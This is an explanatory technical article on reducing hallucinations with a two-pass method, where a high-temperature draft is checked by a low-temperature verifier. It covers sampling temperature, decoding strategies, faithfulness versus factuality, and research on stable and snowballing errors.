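# Removing hallucinated content from model-generated text with a second, low-temperature verification pass

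## The two-pass method and the terms it uses

Two-pass generation produces text with two calls to a large language model. The first call writes a draft with a lot of randomness, so that wording and details vary from run to run. The second call, with much less randomness, removes or softens claims in the draft that the evidence does not support. The aim is to keep the variety while removing invented details, which researchers call hallucinations.

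A model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This random choice is called sampling. After "the pump stopped because of a", a model might give most of the probability to "fault", some to "leak" and a little to "surge", so sampling will occasionally pick "surge". The model then continues from text that includes "surge", and the next sentence may well be about the electricity supply.

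Temperature is the number T that divides the token scores before a token is drawn. A low T concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens, while a high T gives unlikely tokens more chance. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a question about the capital of France. The answer is "Paris" at the low setting and "Paris, though some consider Lyon a cultural capital" at the high setting, which adds an unrequested remark. Above some temperature, the text becomes incoherent. In the pretests for *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), some responses at about 1.6 and above, on a scale that runs to 2, began coherently and then drifted into odd symbols and fragments of other languages.

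### Why people want varied drafts

People often ask models for a slogan, a story, or four versions of a notice to choose from. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sorted about 26,000 open-ended requests from chatbot logs and found that 58% asked for creative content and 15% for brainstorming. Models handle these requests poorly. The researchers drew 50 answers per model to each of 100 requests, at a temperature of 1.0, and measured their similarity on a scale where randomly paired answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, the average similarity was above 0.8. When 25 models wrote a metaphor about time, most of the answers compared it to a river.

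Developers need variety on a larger scale because they now train models partly on text that other models wrote. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models, and such synthetic text made up about 13% of the smaller one's training mix, from a pool of some 4.4 trillion generated tokens. The Laguna developers name two aims that sometimes compete: "grounding", or faithfulness to the input, and "entropy", or diversity. Two-pass generation can be read as an attempt to achieve both by giving each aim a separate model call.

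Model-generated text can also serve as test cases. In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026), a model read a simulated airline's policy document, extracted 30 requirements and wrote a routine, an edge-case and an adversarial scenario for each. The scenarios needed to vary because ninety near-copies of one would have caught few faults in the customer-service agent under test.

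A higher temperature makes text more varied but can also make it less complete or less accurate. In one configuration of *ROMAN* (2026), a system that generates scenarios for testing self-driving cars, raising the generation temperature from 0.25 to 1.25 increased a measure of distinct wording from 0.08 to 0.20 but reduced the completeness score from 0.96 to 0.75. In *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*, Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023) had GPT-3 write labelled examples for training small classifiers, and a higher temperature produced more diverse examples but more wrong labels. Correcting every wrong label afterwards in the most heavily diversified data raised the classifiers' accuracy by 14.4 percentage points, whereas removing off-topic examples had little effect. Repairing the data after generation was an early approach similar to the two-pass method, with human judgement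 instead of a second model call.

Temperature may not be the right source of variety. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) argues that it varies the choice of words but not the choice of concepts. The temperature test in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this view. On one diversity count, 990 ideas from people scored 209, while GPT-4o's ideas scored 89 at a temperature of 1.0 and 97 at 1.5. At 2.0 the output was too garbled to score. For this reason, current practice has partly moved away from relying on temperature. In *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), a framework for generating synthetic data, users set the topic, persona and difficulty of each item before the model writes it, and validators and model judges then check the output. The checking step is therefore useful even when the variety doesn't come from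 temperature.

### The two steps

The writer is the model call that produces the draft in the first step, usually at a higher temperature. The checker is the call that reads the draft in the second step and judges its claims. A claim is a short statement from the draft that a reader could judge on its own. The verification pass is the whole second step, including the checker's judgements and the edits that follow from them. If the writer and checker are the same model, the pass is a self-check.

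George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, built a broadly similar pass for summaries of academic papers. Their system splits a summary into claims, checks each one against the abstracts, collects criticisms of the claims that failed, and asks the model to revise the summary using those criticisms.

Writing at a low temperature from the start would make the text less varied. The checker doesn't need variety because its task is narrower than the writer's: it only has to label an existing statement "supported" or "unsupported". *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) also points out that when the only error in a good answer is an unsupported modifier, a local revision preserves more of the useful work.

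Several current models do not let the user choose a temperature, so the two-pass method cannot be followed literally on them. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* model card, for a model launched in June 2026, temperature must be 1.0 or left unset. The documentation from Kimi, the hosted service of the Chinese lab Moonshot, lists the setting as unmodifiable for kimi-k2.6. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer who requested 0.1 got an error message that the model accepted only the default of 1. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference cautions that parameter support differs by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. Anyone who wants to write at a high temperature and check at a low one therefore needs a service that still exposes the setting, or an open-weight model on their own machines. Both passes are still possible on the other models, but the difference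 between them has to come from the instructions.

### Unsupported and false

"Hallucination" has had several meanings, and the differences matter when deleting hallucinations automatically. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then adopted it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counted a summary as hallucinated if any part of it was unsupported by the document, but exempted paraphrase and anything a reader could infer. Later writers widened the term to cover any fluent statement that is factually wrong. Liu and colleagues illustrate the resulting confusion with a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. If a model answers that he is fictional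 and has no address, its answer is factually correct but contradicts the passage.

Faithfulness means that a text agrees with a given source, and factuality means that it agrees with the world. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *HalluLens* for distinguishing the two, because a model can fail at either one alone and the remedies differ.

Most statements are both faithful and factual, or neither. Confusion arises when a statement is only one of the two. Maynez and colleagues give the example of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary correctly placed the election in 2016, though the article never gives the year. Another system called the candidate Nigel, which was neither in the article nor true. Bang and colleagues illustrate the reverse case with an invented document that puts the 2024 Olympics on Mars. If the question is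 where the Games took place according to the document, "Mars" is faithful but false, while "Paris" is true but unfaithful. Huang gives a more ordinary example, in which a passage names the previous holder of an office. Copying that name is faithful to the passage but out of date.

An unsupported claim is one that the chosen evidence does not back, whether or not the claim is true. This matches George and Stuhlmüller's rule, under which a claim is hallucinated if the supplied source does not back it, even if other sources would. Liu and colleagues first name the "world" that settles the question (a document, a database, or the real world), then judge each claim true, false or unknown against it. Only a false claim makes the text a hallucination. The two rules therefore differ on details the source does not address. George and Stuhlmüller's stricter rule is the workable one for a verification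 pass, because a checker with a single document can establish that the document does not address a claim far more easily than that the claim is false. Hallucinated content in this sense presents an unsupported claim as fact.

The strict rule has a drawback: it rejects some true statements. This hardly mattered in 2020, when Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the details their systems had added from outside the document were wrong. Current models are far more advanced than those systems, and there is no reason to expect the same proportion today.

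Inferred claims are harder to classify. One summary in *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) correctly mentions three fugitives although the source never states the number. The claim is supported because a reader can work it out. George and Stuhlmüller, however, reject a summary's inference that a transport policy aimed at sustainability unless the source states that goal. Both verdicts seem right, but telling such cases apart takes judgement, which a checker will have to exercise many times in a long draft.

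### A worked example

Suppose the source is a three-sentence entry in a maintenance log:

> On 3 March the pump at Station 4 stopped for 40 minutes. Staff restarted it by hand. The cause is not known.

A writer at a high temperature turns it into this draft:

> On 3 March the **ageing** pump at Station 4 failed for 40 minutes **after a power surge**. **Two** **engineers** restarted it by hand.

The draft reads well, and four details in it go beyond the log.

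| Detail in the draft | What the log contains | How the draft goes beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| "ageing" | Nothing about the pump's age or condition | Adds a property, and hints at a reason for the stop |
| "after a power surge" | "The cause is not known" | Adds an event, and implies the cause that the log leaves open |
| "two" | "Staff", with no number | Adds a count that no reader could work out from the log |
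| "engineers" | "Staff" | Narrows a general word to one occupation |

The surge is the most serious of these because a reader will take "after a power surge" as an explanation, and according to the log there is none yet. The other three fill gaps in the log. A strict checker might also question the change from "stopped" to "failed", but most readers would accept it as a paraphrase.

All four details could be true. If the shift rota listed two engineers on duty, someone might confirm part of the second sentence. It would still be unsupported as long as the log is the only evidence, but adding the rota to the evidence could change the verdict on the same draft. A claim is "unsupported" only relative to a particular body of evidence, so whoever runs the pass has to choose the evidence first.

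A good verification pass might return "On 3 March the pump at Station 4 failed for 40 minutes. Staff restarted it by hand." If the checker also deleted "by hand", that would be a false removal, which is the deletion or weakening of a supported claim. Coverage is the share of the draft's information that remains after the pass. The cleaned text shows two minor drawbacks of the method. It nearly repeats the log, because most of what made the draft different had to be removed. It also still lacks the log's last sentence, that the cause is not known, because the writer left it out and the checker judges only the claims in the draft.

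### What the method takes for granted

No published experiment appears to have tested the full method, in which a high-temperature pass writes the text and a low-temperature pass checks it. The case for the method therefore has to rest on studies of its parts and on five assumptions.

1. A higher temperature adds unsupported details. If it does not, the draft needs no special treatment for having been written hot. The link is looser than the common advice suggests: in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), about 40% of the combinations of model, context length and hardware gave their best overall accuracy at a temperature above zero.

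2. A checker can find the unsupported details. "Ageing" is a single adjective in a plausible sentence. The errors that George and Stuhlmüller found in summaries were often of this size, such as a slight exaggeration of a result or an implied link between two independent findings.

3. A low temperature makes the checker dependable. It certainly makes the checker more repeatable. But *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), which deals with industrial uses of language models, notes that a low temperature cannot prevent errors that come from missing, outdated or wrong associations in the model itself. A checker with such a gap may give the same wrong verdict every time.

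4. Removing the unsupported details costs little. That holds for the power surge. It is less clear for a true and helpful addition like the year of the London election, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) allows that correct additions of this kind could make a summary better.

5. The same model can do both jobs. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one model writes training data and verifies it, with both steps at a temperature of 0.8, so the arrangement is in use even without a cold checker. Huang's objection is that a model verifying itself still draws on the same knowledge. The way the check is set up matters too. When George and Stuhlmüller simply asked GPT-4 to find the false claims in its own summary and revise, the average number of detected hallucinations rose from 1.55 to 2.13, but it fell when the model checked the sentences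 one at a time.

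## How a higher sampling temperature adds unsupported details

The first assumption behind two-pass generation is that a higher temperature adds unsupported details. It can do so because of the way a model picks each token.

### From scores to probabilities

The formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities is the softmax. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

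> pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add to 1. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's own distribution. Changing T keeps the tokens in the same order of probability but changes the ratios between their probabilities. A token that is 7 times as likely as another at T = 1 is 49 times as likely at T = 0.5 and about 3.7 times as likely at T = 1.5.

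Suppose a model drafting text is about to write a date. At a temperature of 1, the right date has a probability of 0.70, and three wrong dates have 0.10 each.

| Temperature | Right date | Each wrong date | Chance of an error | Chance of no error in ten such details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 2% | 6% | 55% |
| 1.0 | 70% | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 55% | 15% | 45% | 0.3% |

The last column assumes that the ten draws are independent. The model gives the right date the highest probability every time, but at T = 1 only about one draft in 35 gets all ten details right.

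A probability of 0.70 is low for a detail that the writer could copy from a source, but a higher temperature also affects details that the model has learned well. If the right date has a probability of 0.99 and three wrong dates share the rest equally, raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 1.5 increases the chance of an error from 1% to about 6%. The chance of getting ten such details right falls from 90% to 52%.

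Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and sampling gets closer to it as T approaches 0. It would get every date in this example right. A related method, beam search, keeps several partial texts at once and extends the ones with the highest overall probability. Both methods tend to produce repetitive text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, a phrase became more probable each time it recurred, so the text fell into loops. When beam search was used to continue a news story about unicorns in the Andes, it ended up repeating the name of a Mexican university.

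Sampling from the full distribution had the opposite fault of producing text that drifted into nonsense. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but collectively likely enough to matter. Raising the temperature increases the tail's share of the probability. Suppose that, besides the four dates, there are 50,000 nonsense tokens, each with a probability of one in ten million. Their combined probability is 0.5% at T = 1 and about 43% at T = 1.5.

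*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec et al., 2025) gives a general reason why a higher temperature produces more errors. Grammar and meaning rule out most of the vocabulary at most positions, but the softmax still gives every token a nonzero probability. In the simplified case the paper analyses, raising the temperature always lowers quality, while the range of acceptable text the model covers typically grows to a peak and then shrinks.

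Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, as the remedy. It keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to add up to 1, and draws from that set. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, the set in the date example holds the right date and two of the wrong ones, which leaves a 22% chance of an error. Software usually applies the temperature before top-p. At T = 1.5, the top three dates add up to only 85%, so all four stay in the set and the chance of an error is 45%, as before. Top-p removes the nonsense but still lets plausible wrong dates through.

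### Why names, dates and numbers suffer most

A sampler works from probabilities alone, and the same probabilities can mean different things. In the maintenance-log example, the text can say that the pump "stopped", "failed" or "shut down", and any of these is acceptable. The day it stopped has just as many fluent candidates, but only one is correct. *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed et al., 2025) describes these as two kinds of uncertainty, one about which of several good continuations to use and one about which answer is correct. The shape of the distribution does not reliably show which kind is present.

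A wrong name, date or number is usually as grammatical as the right one and fits the sentence equally well, so the wording doesn't lower its probability. *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) points out that changing one token, "1961" to "1962", makes a sentence about Barack Obama's birth false. When a model has learned a fact poorly, the candidates can have nearly equal probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts at one question, even though the prompt asked for an answer only if the model knew it.

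Invented additions such as the "ageing" pump arise a little differently, because the log contains no adjective for the model to copy wrongly. After "On 3 March the", the faithful next token is "pump", and any adjective before it would be unsupported. Dozens of adjectives would read fluently there, and a higher temperature raises their combined probability.

### How one error leads to others

The model chooses each token based on all the text before it, including its own mistakes. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, found signs of this in answers from four open models. Annotators had marked the hallucinated stretches, which were typically six to eight tokens long. Snel and Oh tested how well the spread of the model's probabilities separates hallucinated tokens from sound ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first token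 of a hallucinated stretch scored close to 0.8, though with large differences between answers, while later tokens scored barely above 0.5. It looks as if the error starts where several tokens have similar probabilities, which is where temperature has most influence, and the model then builds on it for the next few words with its usual confidence.

Errors can also spread from one statement to the next. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. A model cannot work out the answers in a single step, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" over 95% of the time. On average, ChatGPT answered 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 17%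 correctly, and both followed their wrong answers with explanations. For example, GPT-4 falsely claimed that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745.

The researchers then presented the false claim from each explanation to the same model in a new session. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. So the models had produced many of these claims to fit an answer they had already given, and could judge them correctly without that answer. This is encouraging for a second pass, although most claims in a draft are much harder to check than whether 13 divides 9677.

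Temperature had little effect in this experiment. The main runs used greedy decoding, and the error rates were about as high at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9. A wrong token is therefore enough to start snowballing, whatever caused it, and sampling at a higher temperature makes wrong tokens more likely.

A later test found that errors spread much less. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies, falsified the opening sentence (by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, for instance) and let the model continue. The share of correct facts was 14 percentage points lower in the falsified openings than in the originals, but only half a point lower in the second sentence. Over all the text after the opening, the biographies with false openings were very slightly more accurate. Within ordinary biographies, a wrong fact made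 the next one a little more likely to be wrong, but the effect didn't last beyond that.

The two results are compatible because the explanation in the first experiment had to justify the wrong answer, while an actor's list of films does not depend on a birthday. An invented cause like the power surge therefore probably does more harm than an invented attribute like "ageing", because later sentences are more likely to build on it.

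Newer models may be less prone to letting earlier errors cause later ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a long series of small additions and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn, even very large ones. But Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Such reasoning is now common. It is unclear whether it works as well for prose, because a draft has to stay consistent with its earlier text, while a running total has one right value at each turn.

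### Two early experiments

The classic evidence that randomness reduces accuracy comes from models that only continued a given text. In *How Decoding Strategies Affect the Verifiability of Generated Text*, Massarelli, Petroni and colleagues (2019) had models continue the 1,000 most visited Wikipedia pages of 2017 from their titles and first sentences. An automatic fact-checker compared the first five sentences of each generated text with Wikipedia and labelled each sentence supported, refuted or unverifiable. The table gives results for the largest model (1.4 billion parameters). Its second column leaves out the unverifiable sentences.

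| Text | Checkable sentences that Wikipedia supports | Distinct four-token sequences per text |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p sampling | 70.8% | 137 |
| Greedy decoding | 78.7% | 67 |
| Beam search | 84.5% | 60 |
| Wikipedia itself | 93.0% | 222 |

Sampling gave more varied and less accurate text, and this was with p at only 0.4. Higher values made the accuracy worse.

However, the fact-checker caught only about 6% of the sentences that people judged false, so Massarelli and colleagues also had people check the texts for 200 of the openings. Under beam search, 64.6% of checkable sentences passed, compared with 42.2% under greedy decoding and 41.4% under top-k sampling, which draws from the k most probable tokens. Beam search therefore kept its advantage over sampling, but greedy decoding had almost none, even though it involves no randomness. But k was set to only 2, so the sampling added little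 randomness.

Repetition also inflates beam search's score, because a true statement made three times counts as three supported sentences. When each fact was counted only once, the sentences that annotators judged supported made up 20.1% of the output under both beam search and top-k sampling. Beam search made fewer false statements but no more distinct true ones.

Lee and colleagues ran a larger test in 2022, with models of up to 530 billion parameters. Their main measure was the share of a continuation's named entities (such as people, places and dates) that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. Some of these unsupported details may be true. For the largest model, the rate was 33.3% under top-p sampling with p = 0.9 and 20.9% under greedy decoding. The diversity score, which compares ten continuations of the same opening, fell from 0.90 to 0.08. Greedy decoding returns the same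 text every time, and ten identical texts can hardly score above 0.1, so this fall is less dramatic than it looks. But greedy decoding was also far more repetitive within a single text.

The gap between sampling and greedy decoding was 12 to 16 points at all five model sizes. The 530-billion-parameter model made fewer entity errors when sampling than a 1.3-billion-parameter model made under greedy decoding, so using a larger model helped more than removing the randomness.

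Both experiments changed the decoding method rather than the temperature, and their models are long out of date. Tests that vary the temperature of newer models give mixed results. In a small test in *Can Hallucinations Help?* (Yuan, Qu and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of molecules were less factually consistent at a temperature of 0.9 than at 0.1. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* found that a higher temperature increased hallucination in some cases and reduced it in others.

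### Preventing the error during decoding

If errors enter at particular tokens, a developer can lower the randomness at those tokens instead of repairing the text afterwards with a verification pass. This stops an error before later text builds on it, and most such methods need no second model call. However, they need access to token probabilities or to the model's internal activations, which hosted services seldom expose in full. They also fall back on the model's most probable token, which helps only if that token is correct.

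Delayed beam search, from Massarelli and colleagues, samples the first few tokens of each sentence and completes the rest with beam search. Sampling one token from the 100 most probable was enough. With the large model, 79.0% of checkable sentences were correct according to the automatic checker, about halfway between top-p and ordinary beam search. The texts contained 112 distinct four-token sequences, nearly twice as many as with beam search. In the human check, delayed beam search produced the largest number of distinct supported facts of the five methods compared.

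Lee and colleagues start from a similar idea, that randomness does more harm late in a sentence than early. "Samuel Witwer's father is" can still become a true sentence, but few of the possible endings are true. Their factual-nucleus sampling therefore shrinks the top-p set as the sentence proceeds. For the t-th token of a sentence, the threshold is

> pₜ = max(ω, p · λᵗ⁻¹)

Here λ sets how fast the threshold decays, and ω is a floor that keeps some variety. The threshold returns to p at the start of each sentence. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the threshold starts at 0.90, falls to 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66 over the next three tokens, and reaches the floor at the twelfth. In the date example at T = 1, the date would always be correct if it were the fourth token of the sentence or later, because the right token's probability of 0.70 already exceeds the threshold.

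With these settings, the 1.3-billion-parameter model had an entity error rate of 42.1%, against 52.4% under ordinary top-p sampling and 39.9% under greedy decoding. Its diversity score was 0.55, compared with 0.88 for top-p and 0.05 for greedy decoding. The method thus kept most of greedy decoding's accuracy with a moderate loss of variety. However, a word's position is only a crude guide to its risk of error. The log entry and the draft in the pump example both open with "On 3 March", so the method would allow the most randomness on the date.

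Selective sampling, the 2025 method of Troshin and colleagues, learns where the risky positions are. It defines the sampling risk of a partial text x as

> risk(x) = R(x) − E[R(x, v)]

R(x) is 1 if greedy decoding from x leads to the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The second term is the average result when the model samples the next token v and then continues greedily. A risk near 1 means that almost any token other than the most likely one leads to a wrong answer. In one arithmetic problem about sports gear, the greedy token set the price of a pair of cleats at 20 dollars and led to the correct total of 115, while the alternative "30" led to 105.

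To find such positions, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B solve math problems, substituted other likely tokens along the way, and recorded which substitutions ruined the result. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the risk from the model's internal activations. During generation, the model decodes greedily where the classifier predicts a high risk and samples at a high temperature elsewhere.

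The baseline for comparison was min-p sampling, which drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. With that fraction set to one tenth, as it was here, the cut-off in the date example would be 0.07, and min-p would keep all three wrong dates. On a combined score for accuracy and diversity across temperatures, selective sampling scored 0.42, 0.47 and 0.30 on three sets of mathematics problems, compared with 0.38, 0.40 and 0.25 for min-p. The advantage was small at temperatures up to 0.5 and grew above that. A method that adjusts the temperature using only the spread of the probabilities did no better than min-p, which is consistent with the point that the spread does not show which kind of uncertainty is present.

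The gains are useful, but mathematics is an easier case because a program can check the final answer. A biography or product description has no single answer to check, so someone would first have to label which tokens carry facts. The classifier also works only for the model it was trained on.

*Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* (2026) trains a small add-on that chooses one of four temperature settings for each token. With the add-on, the model solved over 80% of the test problems on the first attempt. When the add-on received only the spread of the probabilities as input, the model solved about 72%, roughly the same as with fixed settings.

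*Token-Guard* (2026) checks text for signs of hallucination while the model is generating it. The method worked best at temperatures of 0.3 to 0.4. At higher temperatures it detected early errors less well, because the randomness disturbed the internal signals it relies on, so it is poorly suited to high-temperature generation. A separate checker avoids this problem because it reads the finished draft and can run at a different temperature.

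## What a low temperature corrects and what it leaves wrong

A low temperature makes a model give its most probable answer more often, which helps only if that answer is right. It reduces errors that occur when the model assigns the highest probability to the right answer but the sampler picks another, but it doesn't correct stable errors, in which a wrong answer has the highest probability.

If a model gives two possible answers to a question probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at T = 1, raising both to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives their probabilities at another temperature T.

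| Temperature | Error rate if the favoured answer is right | Error rate if the favoured answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 43% | 57% |
| 1.0 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 98% |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature removes sampling errors on questions where the model's most likely answer is right, but makes errors permanent on questions where that answer is wrong. If a model faced equal numbers of these two kinds of question, its overall error rate could be 50% at every temperature, even though its answers to each question changed a lot. So an average error rate that barely changes with temperature can hide large effects in both directions.

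The calculation is exact only for one-token answers. In a longer answer, taking the most probable token at every step doesn't always produce the most probable answer.

### Document questions at four temperatures

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* tested 35 open-weight models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, with eight runs per setting. A program generated the documents by filling templates with facts from a database, so a program could also score the answers without a model as judge. The documents totaled about 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens. Some questions asked for a fact from one document, and some required combining facts from several. Others asked about things that did not exist in the documents, and any specific answer to these counted as fabrication. Of the study's measures, this fabrication is the closest to an invented detail in a draft.

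The table counts which temperature gave the best result in 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware.

| Measure | T = 0 was best | A higher temperature was best |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 | 36 |
| Finding a fact in one document | 42 | 48 |
| Combining facts from several documents | 51 | 39 |
| Avoiding fabrication | 42 | 48 |

Zero is a good choice for someone who has to pick one temperature without testing. The paper compares T = 0 with three higher temperatures, so if temperature made no difference, T = 0 would come out best in about a quarter of the combinations. On fabrication it came out best in 47%, while each of the higher settings came out best in 18% on average. The paper's conclusion that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for the majority of models is therefore too strong as practical advice.

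The differences between temperatures were also small. At the shortest document length, the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 percentage points, though it reached 8 points for Llama 3.1 405B. The gap between the best and worst models was more than 70 points. DeepSeek V3.1's fabrication rate at 128,000 tokens rose from 7.7% at T = 0 to 9.8% at T = 1.

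Stable errors could explain why a higher temperature sometimes reduced fabrication. If a model's most likely response to a question about a non-existent person is an invented answer, it will give that answer every time at T = 0. At T = 1 it will sometimes give the less likely but correct response that the documents don't mention the person. The study did not test this explanation.

### Errors that survive resampling

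Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured stable errors more directly. They asked five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters 22,267 factual questions, many of them on obscure subjects. At T = 0, the models got 52% to 62% of the questions wrong, and none of these errors came from random sampling. In 5% to 16% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, the average token probability was at least 0.95. Examples of these near-certain errors include the claims that Guillermo del Toro directed *Star Wars* and that Ian Fleming wrote *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*.

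The researchers then took 1,000 near-certain errors from two of the models and sampled ten new answers to each question at several temperatures.

| Temperature | Mistral-7B repeats the wrong answer | Mistral-7B gives the right answer | Qwen3-8B repeats the wrong answer | Qwen3-8B gives the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94% | 1% | 96% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 4% | 87% | 3% |
| 0.7 | 68% | 7% | 72% | 6% |
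| 1.0 | 44% | 12% | 50% | 11% |

At higher temperatures the models repeated themselves less, but they mostly replaced one wrong answer with another.

What the figures for repeated answers measure is not entirely clear. The appendix describes them as a share of samples, while the main text describes them as the share of errors that came back consistently. The main text's version fits the arithmetic better, because an answer of four or five tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, should recur in about four samples out of five even at T = 1. If that version is right, the table understates how persistent these errors are. But the researchers chose these errors for their high probability, so some persistence was inevitable, and less confident errors would vary more.

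Newer models make stable errors too. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) sampled at least ten answers per question at T = 1 from four models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and grouped the answers by meaning. Among the questions on which a model hallucinated, all the answers fell into a single group in 39% of cases for a set of ambiguous questions and 99% for a set of financial summaries. The 99% figure probably overstates the problem, because the grouping relied on overall text similarity, and two summaries that differ in one wrong number are very similar.

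A stable error may depend on the prompt. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked directly. Other prompts with the same meaning still led the model to wrong answers, sometimes with high certainty. In a verification pass, the checker's prompt differs from the writer's. The same model may therefore reject a detail when asked to judge it as a claim, even if it gets that detail wrong at every temperature when writing. This happened with many of the false explanations in the snowballing experiment.

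### Why older experiments showed a larger effect

Lee and colleagues found 12 to 16 percentage points more entity errors under sampling than under greedy decoding, far more than the 2-point gap in the document study. The results are compatible because the studies used different models and tasks and measured different kinds of errors.

Lee and colleagues used models trained only to continue text. Further training to follow instructions concentrates the probabilities on fewer tokens, so changing the temperature has less effect. Huang and colleagues tracked this concentration in a family of Llama models whose answers stayed about three tokens long at every stage of training. Before the further training, the spread of probabilities for the first token was equivalent to an even choice among about 38 tokens, and afterwards to one among about 7.

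The older task, continuing a Wikipedia article, also gave the model more chances to invent details. It could add a name or date in almost any sentence, and each one was another random draw that could be wrong. A question about a document usually has one short answer, which the model can often copy. When the model gets such a question wrong, the cause is more likely to be a stable error, such as a tendency to answer unanswerable questions.

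The effect of temperature also depends on model size. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models on six kinds of task at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9. Summary scores varied across temperatures by up to 154% for models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, but by only 4% for those with more than 40 billion. Translation scores still varied by up to 77% in the largest models. However, the summary score measures word overlap with a reference summary, so an invented adjective could easily go undetected.

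Writing a long draft with a current model is similar to the task in the older experiments, but the model is closer to those in the newer ones. A high temperature therefore probably adds some unsupported details, but fewer than the older figures suggest. A draft written at T = 0 would also need checking because it would contain stable errors.

### What the checker gains from a low temperature

The checker's errors can also be either random or consistent. If a checker would label a claim "supported" 55% of the time at T = 1, it will always do so at T = 0. If the claim is unsupported, the low temperature turns an error that happened about half the time into one that happens every time.

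Most of the evidence on how temperature affects model judges comes from models that compare or score whole texts, a looser task than labelling claims. In that setting, a low temperature clearly makes verdicts more repeatable. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarizes earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at T = 0 but as little as 70% of the time at T = 1.

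Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. At T = 1, an average of 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's went against the model's own majority. Each model was completely consistent on roughly three questions in ten, but went against its majority more than 20% of the time on about as many others. At T = 0, the average rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

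Lowering the temperature improves consistency more reliably than accuracy. *LLM4Trust* (2026), which used models to evaluate trust, found more consistent answers at lower temperatures but no clear relation between temperature and accuracy. In a small test in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread of its scores for one response grew from 0.07 at T = 0 to 1.01 at T = 1. The average of the five scores ranked the responses equally well at all three temperatures, with a correlation of about 0.88 with the true order. But averaging removes much of the noise, so a single score at T = 1 would have ranked them less accurately.

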